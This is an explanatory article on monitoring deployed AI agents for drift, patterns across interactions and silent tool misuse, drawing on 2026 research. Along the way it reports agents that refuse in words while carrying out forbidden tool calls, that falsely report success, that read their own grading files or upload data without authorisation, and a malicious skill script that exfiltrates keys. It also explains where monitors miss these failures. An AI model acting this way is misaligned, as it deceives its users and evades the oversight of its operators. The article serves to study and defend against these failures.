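# Monitoring AI agents after deployment: drift, behaviour across interactions, and tool use that raises no alarm

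## What a live agent is and what monitoring it means

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps, to complete a task. A chatbot can explain a shop's refund rules, while an agent can look up the order, decide that a refund is due and pay it. Developers test agents before release, but the tests cover only the tasks their designers thought of, and a live agent then works for months on whatever tasks its users give it. Monitoring means measuring what the agent does after release.

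For agents, that measurement has to cover actions as well as text. Some failures are easy to miss. An agent's behaviour can change even when nobody has changed its settings. It can also do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless, or misuse tools it has permission to use.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot query a database or move money. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a developer guide from the company that makes the Claude models, sets out the usual way round this limit, which is a loop between the model and an ordinary program:

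1. The program sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions and a list of tools. The list gives the name of each tool, its purpose and the parameters it accepts.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to one outside function or service with its parameters filled in.
3. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation.
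4. The program sends the whole conversation back to the model, which chooses again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or stops for some other reason, such as a length limit.

The model therefore never accesses the database or the payment system directly. It receives a description of each tool and the results the tool returns, but not the tool's code. If a tool starts to return wrong data, the model has only that data to work from.

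Developers call the software around the model a harness or scaffolding. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counts the loop, tools, guardrails and conversation management as parts of the harness. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding that gives it tools for "a range of discretionary actions".

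"Discretionary" here means that no script fixes the order of the steps. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an agent that files travel expenses. The expense system flags a hotel charge as too high, and the agent, which has no record of the limit, may pause and ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy before it tries again, a step nobody specified in advance. Two correct runs of the same task can differ in the number and order of their tool calls, so a monitor cannot simply compare each run with one correct sequence.

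A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from request to finish. Its trajectory is the ordered record of the messages, the tool calls and their results, and the model's reasoning where the provider makes it available.

Some agents start every run afresh, while others have memory, which is information they store in one run and read in later ones. According to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, a stored preference can quietly set the parameters of a later tool call, and a months-old summary can outweigh fresh evidence because the agent retrieves it more readily. An agent with memory can therefore behave differently in June than in May because of what it stored in between.

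### Who controls the agent, and who can see it

Most live agents involve at least two parties, and often three. The provider supplies the model or a finished agent product. The deployer, such as a retailer or a bank, puts the agent into use. A tool supplier, such as a payment company, runs a service that the agent calls. One firm can have more than one of these roles.

| Party | Controls | Can see | Cannot normally see |
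|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The model and the systems that serve it; in a finished product, also built-in instructions and defaults | Requests, tool calls and results that pass through its systems, within its privacy commitments | What a deployer's tool did beyond the result it returned |
| Deployer | Choice of model, instructions, tools, permissions, parameters | The conversation, each tool call and its result | Changes inside the provider's or tool supplier's systems |
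| Tool supplier | The code and data behind its tool | The calls it receives, with their parameters | The user's request and the agent's calls to other services |

The division changes when the provider runs the tools. Anthropic runs web searches and some code on its own infrastructure, and one request from the deployer can trigger several of these operations before a response comes back. The deployer receives a record of what ran, but usually too late to stop it.

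Configuration means everything the deployer sets and records: model name, instructions, tools, permissions and parameters. "No configuration change" therefore means only that nothing in the deployer's records has changed, though much else can change.

Most obviously, the model behind a name can change while the deployer's own settings stay the same. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company pointed the name "chat-latest" at a newer model on October 7, 2026, as it does regularly, and it recommends other models for production use.

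Fixed model names reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits to not changing the weights (the numbers that training produced) or the configuration behind an existing model ID. It also warns that the surrounding systems can change: the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers, and the sampling step that picks each piece of text from the model's probabilities. These updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, and Anthropic says they are the most likely cause when a previously stable model ID starts to behave unexpectedly.

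A repair, like a fault, can make an operator's record of an agent's normal behaviour out of date. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. An agent that judges photographs of damaged goods would presumably have become better at it that day, but its operator would have been comparing it with a record of its behaviour before the fix.

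An agent can also change when its provider changes a default setting. On October 30 OpenAI changed its Agents API, a managed service for building agents, to condense long conversations in the background unless the deployer chooses otherwise. Deployers who had never touched that setting had made no change of their own to record.

A provider can change even more in a finished product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent in March and April 2026 to three changes the company made: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that repeatedly discarded earlier reasoning, and a new line in the built-in instructions. Users affected by the bug reported that the agent forgot things and made odd tool choices. The changes did not affect customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface.

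Tool suppliers can also make changes that affect a live agent. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, lets a tool server change its list of tools. Under the version dated July 28, 2026, an application is notified of the change only if it has opened a channel to listen for it.

Some of these changes come with a public notice, which a deployer can log alongside its own settings. The log helps explain a shift in behaviour afterwards, but it doesn't help with unannounced changes or those the agent makes to its own memory.

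### A refund agent, and three ways it can fail

Suppose a retailer puts an agent in charge of refund requests. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) describes similar customer-service agents from Amazon Web Services.

The agent handles 1,000 runs a day and makes about 5,000 tool calls, or five per run on average. It has five tools: look up order, check policy, issue refund, send message, and escalate to a person. In an ordinary run it looks up the order, checks the policy, issues the refund and writes to the customer. Harder cases need a second look-up or another message, and some go to a member of staff. The retailer is the deployer, an AI company is the provider, and a payment firm supplies the service that the refund tool uses.

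**Drift without configuration change** is a lasting change in the agent's behaviour while the deployer's recorded configuration stays the same. For example, the number of runs in which the agent issues a refund without first checking the policy rises from about 20 a day in March to about 50 a day by May, but the retailer's log of settings has no new entry.

Reviewers can see **sequence-level behaviour** only by looking at several interactions together. For example, one customer reports a damaged item nine times in a month, and the agent refunds $40 each time. A reviewer who opened any one of the nine trajectories would find a polite request, a policy check and a permitted refund, but the retailer would probably not have agreed to all nine. People often call such behaviour "emergent". In its plain sense, the word means only that the pattern appears across the series and not in any single interaction.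 It does not imply that the model has acquired a new ability.

**Unalerted tool-use deviation** is tool use that departs from what the task requires without setting off an alarm. The agent has permission for every call, and every call succeeds. For example, a customer asks when a parcel will arrive. The agent looks up that order and then six more, which belong to other people on the same street. The look-up tool accepts any order number, so all seven calls succeed, and the customer receives a correct answer.

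The three can overlap. If the retailer's agent rarely looked up strangers' orders needlessly in March but often did so in May, its tool use would have drifted, and each needless look-up would also be a deviation.

### How monitoring reached AI systems

Operators monitored software long before it contained language models. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) trace the history of monitoring from DevOps, a way of working that combines software development with day-to-day operation and that the industry was settling on by 2008. DevOps teams automated their tests and ran them earlier in development. In operation, they mostly checked whether a service was up, how fast it responded and how often it returned errors.

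Machine learning models can fail in ways that such measures miss. A model that predicts demand or detects fraud can run without errors while its predictions get worse, because the incoming data no longer resemble the data it learned from. MLOps, the equivalent discipline for these models, extended automated monitoring to them. Models that generate text are harder still to monitor, because the same input can produce different outputs and several may be acceptable. Firms have since proposed "LLMOps" for language models and "AgentOps" for agents. Rao and colleagues caution that the older toolkits provide only a small part of what more advanced AI systems need.

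NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 study from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, defines "post-deployment" as the period after an AI system has gone into at least partial working operation. "Monitoring" is any type of measurement in that period, potentially continuous, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. This definition is broad enough to include both a field study that runs once a year and an alarm that fires within seconds. The scope is limited to the system and the components that interact with it directly, which excludes matters such as economic trends or how widely people use AI. For an agent, those components seem to include the tools it calls.

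The authors began with 23 papers and a draft set of categories, which they prepared partly by giving the papers' abstracts to three language models. They then held three workshops in April and May 2025. The first two brought together 33 people from federal agencies and 26 outside experts, and the third drew 157 participants through the NIST AI Consortium. The collection of papers grew to 87, with a cutoff of June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme.

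The result is good evidence of what practitioners found difficult in 2025, but it isn't a test of any monitoring method. The cutoff also matters because the field is moving quickly. OpenAI opened its Agents API to the public in September 2026, fifteen months after the cutoff.

The six categories that came out of this work each have a guiding question. The last column applies them to the refund agent.

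| Category | Guiding question in NIST AI 800-4 | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Do refunds follow the policy? |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Do tool calls succeed, and how quickly? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Do customers understand why they received a refusal? |
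| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Can a customer's message trick it into paying? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Does it respect consumer and privacy law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do wrongful refusals fall mostly on one group of customers? |

Drift fits clearly under functionality monitoring, because Rao and colleagues list detecting it among that category's difficulties. The other two failures are harder to classify. Nine refunds to one customer might be a functionality fault, or a security problem if the customer has learned what to write to get them. The look-ups of strangers' orders could belong to functionality, security or compliance. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap. This does little harm in a survey, but in a company that gives each category to a different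 team, a case like the nine refunds could easily end up with no team responsible for it.

NIST AI 800-4 also records open questions about baselines, how often to monitor, and who is responsible. It focuses on generative AI and mentions agents only in remarks on the cost of monitoring long agentic tasks, identifiers for tracking agents, and the difficulty of recording the state of many agents at once. NIST is addressing agents mainly through separate work, including the AI Agent Standards Initiative that NIST (2026) announced in February. In its January request for information on agent security, NIST asked how operators could detect incidents after deployment and how far they can currently undo an agent's unwanted series of actions.

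## Why checks built for text generation miss agent failures

A company that monitors a text generator typically samples its responses, has people or a second language model score each one, and raises an alarm when the average score falls too far. It also watches the service for errors, delays and outages. These checks work reasonably well for a chatbot that explains refund rules, because the chatbot produces only text.

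The routine rests on six assumptions, which operators tend to carry over when they replace the chatbot with an agent:

1. The response is the unit to score.
2. Responses are independent of one another.
3. Any harm lies in the text.
4. Unchanged settings mean unchanged behaviour.
5. An average score summarises performance.
6. Correct answers are available for comparison.

In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) describe five ways in which agents break the assumptions of conventional software tests, such as the assumption that a repeated test gives the same result. Of the 262 papers they mapped, only 14 dealt mainly with behaviour over time, compared with 105 on behavioural evaluation. These counts show that change after release has had little attention, though they don't measure the quality of the work.

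According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a system can pass every check on the service itself while giving one group of users wrong answers. Of the public AI incidents the paper could verify, it classes 53% as silent. Incidents become public only after somebody notices them, so silent failures may well make up a larger share of all failures.

### A good reply can follow a failed task

The refund agent issues a payment and updates a database record. It then describes this work in its final message, and that description can be wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where the agent tells the user that the task is complete but the system's state shows it isn't. On tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, false success made up 45% to 48% of failures in the domains where only the agent could use tools, but 3% in the telecom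 domain.

Language models acting as judges were poor at spotting it. None of the five judges exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 on tau2-bench under any prompt, even with the full task specification. AUROC is the probability that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen bad run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found much the same in 660 runs of simulated airline and retail service, where success depended on the final state of the database. A judge model labelled 99% of the runs as failures. Ranking the runs by the probability it assigned to failure scored 0.433, no better than chance. Comparing each transcript's text with the text of successful runs scored 0.551, while counting the steps, which doesn't require reading the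 text, scored 0.716. Successful and failed runs could end with the same polite hand-off to a person, so the closing text gave the judge little evidence of which runs had failed.

The agent in that study was weak, with only 64 successes, and most live agents presumably do better. The text comparison's score also depended heavily on which model wrote the customer's messages. On a related set of runs, it scored 0.805 with GPT-4o and 0.547 with a local open model. A text monitor that does well in tests with simulated customers could therefore do much worse with real ones.

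### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Safety filters for chatbots look for harmful text and count a refusal as a safe outcome. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found that all six models tested sometimes refused a harmful request in text while carrying out the forbidden action through tool calls. This still happened in 219 cases when the instructions stressed safety. A monitor that read only the text would have logged each as a success for the safety training.

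In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied whether a refusal in chat predicts a refusal when the model has tools, a related question that matters more for testing before release. They wrote 2,304 prompts for finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets that presented each request as plain chat, with tools, and with tools and added pressure. Twenty fixed rules identified unsafe calls, such as a call whose approval field contained the words "skip approval".

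Five models, when given tools, still made unsafe calls for some of the harmful requests they had refused in chat. In the ordinary version of the test, this happened for 10% of the refused requests with the best model and 52% with the worst. Instructions that stressed safety narrowed the gap between chat and tool use but did not close it. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rate of unsafe calls fell from 37% under neutral instructions to 11%.

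The percentages are weak evidence about today's strongest models, since all five models tested were open models from 2025 or earlier. The set-up also had no memory or planning, and the versions with tools named those tools explicitly, so they differed from the versions without tools in wording as well as in tool access. But the rules take little compute and fired on only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs with tools. An operator who can write down what a forbidden call looks like can use rules to detect it instead of a language model.

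The look-ups of strangers' orders are harder to catch with a rule. The refund agent has permission to look up any order, and no parameter in those calls is wrong in itself. A rule would have to compare the order the agent looked up with the one the customer had asked about.

### Interactions that depend on one another

Scoring responses one at a time makes sense only if each can be judged alone. In an example from *SafetyDrift* (2026), an agent reads an internal document that contains credentials and then sends an email. Each step looks safe, but together they can leak the credentials. *SafetyDrift* argues that checks on single steps cannot detect such cases, which is true if the check has no access to earlier steps. A check on the email that also had access to a record of what the agent had read could stop the leak.

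The problem is greater across runs, because most monitoring systems check only a sample of them. Suppose the retailer's staff read a random 5% of the refund agent's trajectories. However carefully they read each one, the chance that they see at least two of the nine $40 refunds to the same customer is about 7%, and they would still have to notice that the name was the same.

Memory also links separate runs. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, a 2026 conference paper, tested seven models on 105 scenarios in which the agent had stored a trait of its user, such as impatience or concern about cost. The stored traits affected tool calls even when they were irrelevant. For instance, a refund agent that had noted a customer's impatience might skip the policy check on a later request. An automated process built the scenarios to provoke this fault, so they don't show how often it happens in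 ordinary use.

### The same settings, different advice

An agent's behaviour can change while its settings stay the same, through the data its tools return as well as through its memory. *Sell Me This Stock*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, tested this by replaying 23-turn conversations about investments twice with each of eight language models, once with clean tool data and once with manipulated data. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the study with seven models, gives the details.

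The conversations came from ten users. At each turn the agent used tools to fetch market data and news, then recommended three to five stocks, mostly from a list of ten. Each stock had a risk score from 1 (defensive) to 5 (speculative). For the manipulated sessions the researchers reversed the scores, so that a 5 became a 1, and altered the volatility figures to match. They also added a very risky fund and three misleading headlines.

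In one session with unmanipulated data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a cautious user to consider Verizon, Procter & Gamble, Linde and ExxonMobil. With manipulated data, it suggested Simon Property, 3M and Amazon, all of which had a true risk score of 4. Both times it applied the same sensible rule of keeping to stocks with a score of 2 or less. Someone who read only the second transcript would have found nothing wrong with the reasoning.

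Manipulated data barely changed the usual quality score, NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a list places the best items, according to a reference ranking, near the top. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.744 with clean data and 0.723 with manipulated data. Yet across the eight models, between 65% and 99% of turns in the manipulated sessions included recommendations that didn't fit the user's stated tolerance for risk.

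That second result is less severe than it sounds, because in the seven-model version the clean sessions already broke the user's risk profile in 46% to 78% of turns. One unsuitable stock was enough for a turn to count as a violation, and the agents had few stocks to choose from. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the manipulation raised the rate by about 14 percentage points, from 78% to 93%. The sample was also small, with only ten users. Because the 23 turns of one conversation are not independent, Wu and colleagues treated each user as one unit in their statistical tests.

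A version of the ranking score that subtracts points for unsuitable risk gives a stronger result, falling from 0.467 to 0.290 on the same Claude sessions. An average could therefore reveal the problem, but only after someone had decided to measure suitability.

The study uses "drift" to mean the difference between two paired sessions. For drift to occur without a configuration change, the bad data would have to persist, as it might if a supplier's feed broke and nobody noticed. The agents rarely noticed the bad data, and about 80% of the risk scores they cited repeated the manipulated value. Claude Sonnet detected something odd in roughly 2% of turns but didn't change its recommendations.

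### Steady numbers from a broken system

Averages can also hide failures because easy cases outnumber hard ones. Suppose the agent completes 1,000 runs a day, and one in ten of the refunds it issues without a policy check is wrong. If those refunds rise from 20 to 50 a day, wrong payments rise from two to five, but accuracy falls only from 99.8% to 99.5%. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about audit agents in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*: a high average may reflect routine work while the failures occur in complex cases.

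The researchers tested an alternative on synthetic document sets for 120 fictional manufacturing companies, each with ten files such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. The agent performed part of an audit that looks for debts a company has failed to record. The researchers ran it on both a clean set and a set with one planted error for 100 companies, and on a clean set only for the other 20, for a total of 220 runs. The errors included wrong totals, mismatched quantities and dates out of order, at four levels of difficulty.

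Their monitors worked at three scopes, and used fixed rules and statistics instead of language models as judges.

| Scope | What the monitors examined | Findings | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a run | Documents and processing stages in one run | 10,136, all minor | Mostly one fault: the agent read every document as if it were an invoice |
| Across runs | One run against the others | 97, of which 23 critical | Runs with unusually incomplete data or odd timing |
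| Structural | Whether the agent processed every listed document | 220, all critical | The same gap in every run |

The comparison across runs produced 23 findings rated "critical", the second-highest of four levels on the study's severity scale. They would have been easy to miss in a single list with more than 10,000 minor findings, which is a good reason to keep the scopes separate.

The planted errors made no detectable difference to the variation in the monitors' output, which Boston and colleagues had expected to separate runs with errors from clean runs. The researchers knew beforehand that the system was defective. One stage applied an invoice template to everything, and the stage meant to compare documents received no other documents to compare. The agent reported no errors in any run. Because these faults affected every document in the same way, a planted error had little chance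 of showing, and the researchers limit their conclusion to faults of that kind.

The evidence that each scope finds its own type of failure is also weaker than the table suggests. Four of the five authors work for Reins AI, a company in this business. All 220 structural findings came from a quirk of the simulator, which counted hidden system files as documents. The structural monitor therefore found a real mismatch, but not a fault in the agent. And the paper lists the timing check, which produced 74 of the 97 findings across runs, as a within-run monitor.

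The study does show that a broken system can produce steady numbers. The main within-run check produced about 46 findings in every run, with almost no variation. An operator who used the first month of monitoring as the baseline would have included the fault in it.

In this experiment, the researchers had correct answers that would have exposed the failure, because they had planted the errors themselves. Operators of live systems seldom have such answers. Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable reference answers among the main barriers to monitoring whether a system still works as intended, since these answers often arrive late, cost a lot or never come. For example, a customer who receives a refund for an undamaged lamp is unlikely to report the mistake.

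### The case for older methods

Older monitoring methods may work for agents, and operators may simply have applied them to the wrong data. Rao and colleagues cite a suggestion that usable methods may already exist in research that is "simply framed differently". A participant in their workshops pointed to finance, where firms have well-developed ways to look for signs of harm.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) provides decent evidence for this view. Dubey applied classical change detection to records of 2,823 agent runs. The monitor learns from healthy runs what the next step normally looks like, including the action, its result and how long it took. It then adds up small departures from that pattern until the total crosses a limit. Across nine collections of runs, it caught between 48% and 100% of cases in which an agent got stuck in a loop. It caught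 at most 20% of cases in which a tool returned the wrong document.

Even simpler checks did better than the statistical monitor in a direct comparison. One recalculated the agent's stated total from the tool results it had received, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs. These checks require a task with a total to recalculate and a known list of necessary calls. The refund agent has both in ordinary cases but may not in unusual ones.

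Old methods can work even on text. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, simple classifiers based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tau2-bench, well above the language-model judges. For the same amount of human review, the classifiers found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. But these classifiers have to learn from labelled examples.

The statistical monitor had a more serious weakness. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and used it on another with the same tasks and tools, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and ranked failures no better than chance. After recalibration on the new model, it reached an AUROC of 0.885. The unchanged monitor ranked failures that arose naturally, rather than ones Dubey had injected, at or below chance. It raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs even with a reference matched for temperature, the setting that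 controls how random a model's output is. A provider's unannounced update would usually be a smaller change than a switch of model, but it could still disrupt the monitor the deployer relies on to detect it.

The older statistics seem useful for faults such as loops, provided that someone chooses new things to measure and keeps the reference up to date. But their record on naturally occurring failures is still weak. Mirto and colleagues similarly consider software tests still necessary for agents but no longer enough.

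### What better signals repair

Some of the six assumptions fail only because operators record too little, while others fail for reasons that more recording can't fix.

| Assumption | Signal that helps | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| The response is the unit to score | The full trajectory and the final state of the database | Results that appear weeks later or in another firm's systems |
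| Responses are independent | Records linked by customer, account and memory entry | Patterns that nobody thought to link |
| Harm lies in the text | Tool calls with their parameters | Permitted calls that are wrong only for the task at hand |
| Unchanged settings mean unchanged behaviour | Fixed tasks repeated over time; logs of memory and tool results | Finding the cause of a change inside another company's systems |
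| An average summarises performance | Separate figures for hard cases and serious failures | Failures too rare to count reliably |
| Correct answers are available | Later outcomes, recalculation and independent data | Cases that depend on judgement |

Checking tool calls and database states fixes much of the problem, because they show the operator what the agent did. The retailer probably already has most of this information, in its order system if not in its monitoring system. Problems with averages are also fairly easy to fix once the operator has decided which failures matter.

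The hardest problem to fix is the lack of correct answers to check against, and another language model doesn't necessarily provide them. In *Sell Me This Stock*, asking the agent to verify its own recommendations failed because the check used the same manipulated data. Checking against the model's own general knowledge detected manipulation better, flagging 99% to 100% of manipulated turns on one leading model, but it didn't make the recommendations more suitable.

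The paper therefore calls for a suitability check against a data source that the agent cannot influence. For the refund agent, that could be the carrier's delivery records or the warehouse's log of returned goods. Wu and colleagues found that one such check, a comparison with the original risk scores, caught every full manipulation but missed changes of one point or less, which fell below its threshold and still produced 61% of the difference in recommendations. The agent also kept recommending unsuitable stocks after the manipulation had been flagged, so the alarm has to go to a person or program that can stop the agent.

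## What to record and what to compare it with

An operator can compare an agent's behaviour in May with its behaviour in March only if the March records are detailed enough. Monitoring software stores each run as a trace, which is the trajectory in machine-readable form plus the conditions under which the agent worked. Those conditions matter because different causes can produce the same tool calls. If the refund agent checks the policy less often, the reason could be a new model, an edited instruction, a reworded tool description or a note in its memory.

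### What a usable trace holds

| What to record | In the refund agent | What goes unseen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested, and model that answered | The name in the settings and the name in the provider's response | A provider pointing a name at a newer model |
| Agent version and instructions | The full text of the instructions | An edit that nobody entered in the log of settings |
| Tool schemas | The name, description and parameters of each tool, as the model received them | A supplier's new description that changes when the agent uses the tool |
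| Parameters of each call | Order number, refund amount | Look-ups of strangers' orders |
| Result of each call | Delivery status, policy text | Wrong data that the agent then follows correctly |
| Memory reads and writes | A note that a customer is impatient, and the later runs that retrieved it | A stored note that leads the agent to skip a policy check weeks later |
| Permissions in force | The refund limit at the time of the call | Whether a large refund broke the limit or somebody had raised it |
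| Approvals | Who approved a refund, when, and what they saw | Refunds that bypassed approval, or an approver who accepts everything within seconds |
| Identifiers and times | Customer, order and run; start of each step | Nine refunds to one customer, or a policy check that came after the payment |

Without the model's version, the retailer would still see policy checks fall but would struggle to find out why. It would probably never learn about the strangers' orders without parameters, so a deployer who cannot add everything at once should start with parameters and customer identifiers. Instructions and tool schemas rarely change, so the retailer can save space by storing each version once and putting a short code for it in every trace.

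### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software records what it does, so that monitoring products from different companies can read the same data. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, with labelled fields called attributes. The spans of a run form a tree, with one span for the whole run and others beneath it for the model calls and tool calls.

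The project also publishes "semantic conventions", which set the names of the attributes. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a vendor's overview, the conventions for generative AI now define operations for creating and invoking an agent, running a workflow of several agents, planning, executing a tool and using memory. Separate conventions cover calls over the Model Context Protocol.

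The conventions are still unfinished. In June 2026 the project moved them to their own repository, which had no official release as of August 21. On December 4, Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, reported that everything in the repository still had the status "Development", so names can change. For example, version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to Greptime (2026). After such an upgrade, a chart that counts runs by the old name drops to zero even though the agent is running as usual. It helps to store the version of the conventions with each trace.

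The contents of a trace also depend on whether the conventions require, recommend or merely allow each attribute. The April 2026 text of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires the name of the operation and, for calls to an agent service, the provider. It requires the agent's name and version, the conversation's identifier and the requested model when the software has them. It only recommends recording temperature and token counts. Instructions and messages are "opt-in", meaning the software omits them unless the deployer turns them on. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also makes tool definitions opt-in, and Holloran lists the arguments of tool calls as opt-in too.

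For the refund agent, a default trace would therefore record seven look-ups in a run that normally needs one, but not the seven order numbers. An analyst could see that the run was unusual but not whether the orders belonged to strangers or to one customer with seven parcels. The nine $40 refunds are even harder to find because each was in a separate conversation, and the conversation identifier only links messages within one conversation. To link the refunds, the retailer has to add a customer identifier itself. It will presumably also have to design fields for permissions and approvals, which are not among the operations in Wang's overview.

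OpenTelemetry's conventions have separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, and a deployer should keep both. OpenTelemetry warns that the provider field can be wrong when a hosting platform passes requests to another company's model, because the recording software can only fill it in to the best of its knowledge.

Companies may also use the same name for different measurements. Holloran gives the example of the count of input tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. Under the conventions, this count should include cached tokens, which the provider has kept from an earlier request. OpenAI includes them in its figure, but Anthropic does not. If a deployer copied each company's number directly and switched from OpenAI to Anthropic, input per run could appear to fall sharply even though the agent was doing the same work.

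Busy services often keep only a sample of their traces. The conventions list a few attributes that should be set when a span starts, so that sampling software can use them to decide whether to keep the trace. Sampling at that point cannot favour runs that end badly, because the outcome is not yet known. At 5,000 calls a day, the retailer can easily keep tool names, times and identifiers for every run and sample only the long texts.

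Someone also has to write the code that fills in the fields. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes the work for each new agent framework as finding places to attach the recording code, mapping the framework's operations to the conventions, testing the result and maintaining it as the framework changes. This takes substantial engineering time, and OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of it, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code. Memory may need extra work because every agent tool stores it in its own format, as Thines complains in *Agent memory needs its OpenTelemetry moment* (2026). A deployer may be able to log each memory read in a standard way and still need special code to compare what the agent had stored in March and in May.

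### What an agent's own log omits

All these fields come from the agent or the software around it. The smallest unit in a trajectory is a single action, but one action can start a program that does many things. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that observes the agent from outside. It runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and records system calls from the agent and every program it starts. System calls are the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, starts another program or connects to the network.

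One of their examples involves a skill, which is a folder of guidance and scripts that an agent can consult. An attacker adds a line to a skill for checking citations, telling the agent to run a script that supposedly refreshes a cache. The trajectory records one successful command, but the system calls show a program opening the user's private keys and connecting to an unknown server. The script then runs the citation check that the user expected, so the final result looks normal too. Harmless steps can also involve much more activity than the trajectory shows. In one run, a single step contacted the reference service Crossref 35 times to look up seven titles.

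The researchers tested this kind of attack with five malicious scripts, one each for data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and a backdoor. The agent ran each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. Fixed rules checked the system calls for reads of credentials, changes outside the working folder, programs from untrusted places and connections to hosts not on a list. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and the rules caught 14 of the 18. The rules raised no alarm in the other 32 runs.

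All four misses involved the backdoor script. It added a malicious destination to the settings of Git, the tool that stores and shares versions of code, but the agent never sent anything there. The change stayed inside the permitted folder, so no rule applied. Recording every system call does not help if no rule covers the harmful one, and adding a destination in Git is often legitimate.

A second experiment ran three models three times each on 77 ordinary tasks. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed the task's tests. Two of the researchers read AgentSpy's reports on these 88 and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 (18%). In 6 (7%), all with the same DeepSeek model, the agent had read the files used to grade it. In 15 (17%), it had reached the result without using some or all of the guidance it was given.

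These percentages are evidence against relying on final results, but weaker evidence of gaps in the agent's log. The comparison was with outcome tests, and a careful reader of the trajectories might have noticed some of the same behaviour. One unusual run was enough to flag a combination, and the definition of "unrelated" was broad enough to include a web search that the citation task's instructions had not mentioned but many users would consider sensible. The evidence that trajectories leave things out comes from the scripts, where the agent's log had one line and the operating system recorded the rest.

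The log may also be unreliable. Bühler and colleagues note that a trajectory holds only what the agent reports, and that some providers return the model's reasoning in encrypted form. They cite cases that OpenAI began to disclose in September 2026. In one, an agent already had the correct data but uploaded it to a public website without authorisation to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. The user would have seen a correct answer with a working link.

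Observing an agent from outside seems to slow it little. The researchers timed 12 tasks with and without the recording tools and found no significant difference, although with ten runs per condition they could have detected only large effects. All the experiments used one coding agent in isolated test environments. For live services, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of its eBPF Instrumentation on October 30. The software monitors running Linux applications without changes to their source code, starting with request rates, errors, delays and the connections between services.

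How much this helps depends on where the agent acts. A coding agent works through files and commands, which show up clearly in system calls. The refund agent works mostly in other companies' systems or in the retailer's order database. The operating system would record a connection to the payment firm, but the connection is normally encrypted, so the record would not show the order or the amount. The nearest outside records for this agent are the database's access log and the payment firm's list of refunds. If the retailer checks that list against its traces every day, a refund with no matching run means either that the traces are incomplete or that something else is using the agent's credentials.

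### Personal data and divided logs

Holloran gives good reasons for leaving content out of traces by default. Prompts contain personal data and can exceed the size limits of many monitoring products, and a tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's own database. But the retailer cannot detect look-ups of other customers' orders without recording information about the orders, and putting order numbers in a trace exposes those customers to every engineer who reads it.

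Part of the solution is to compare the customer numbers when the call happens, because the retailer's software then has both the number of the customer who is asking and the number of the customer who placed the order. It can record whether they match in a single field of the trace. It can also replace the customer's number with a code that stays the same across runs, which is enough to count nine refunds to one person. Someone with the key can usually trace such a code back to the customer, so it still needs protection.

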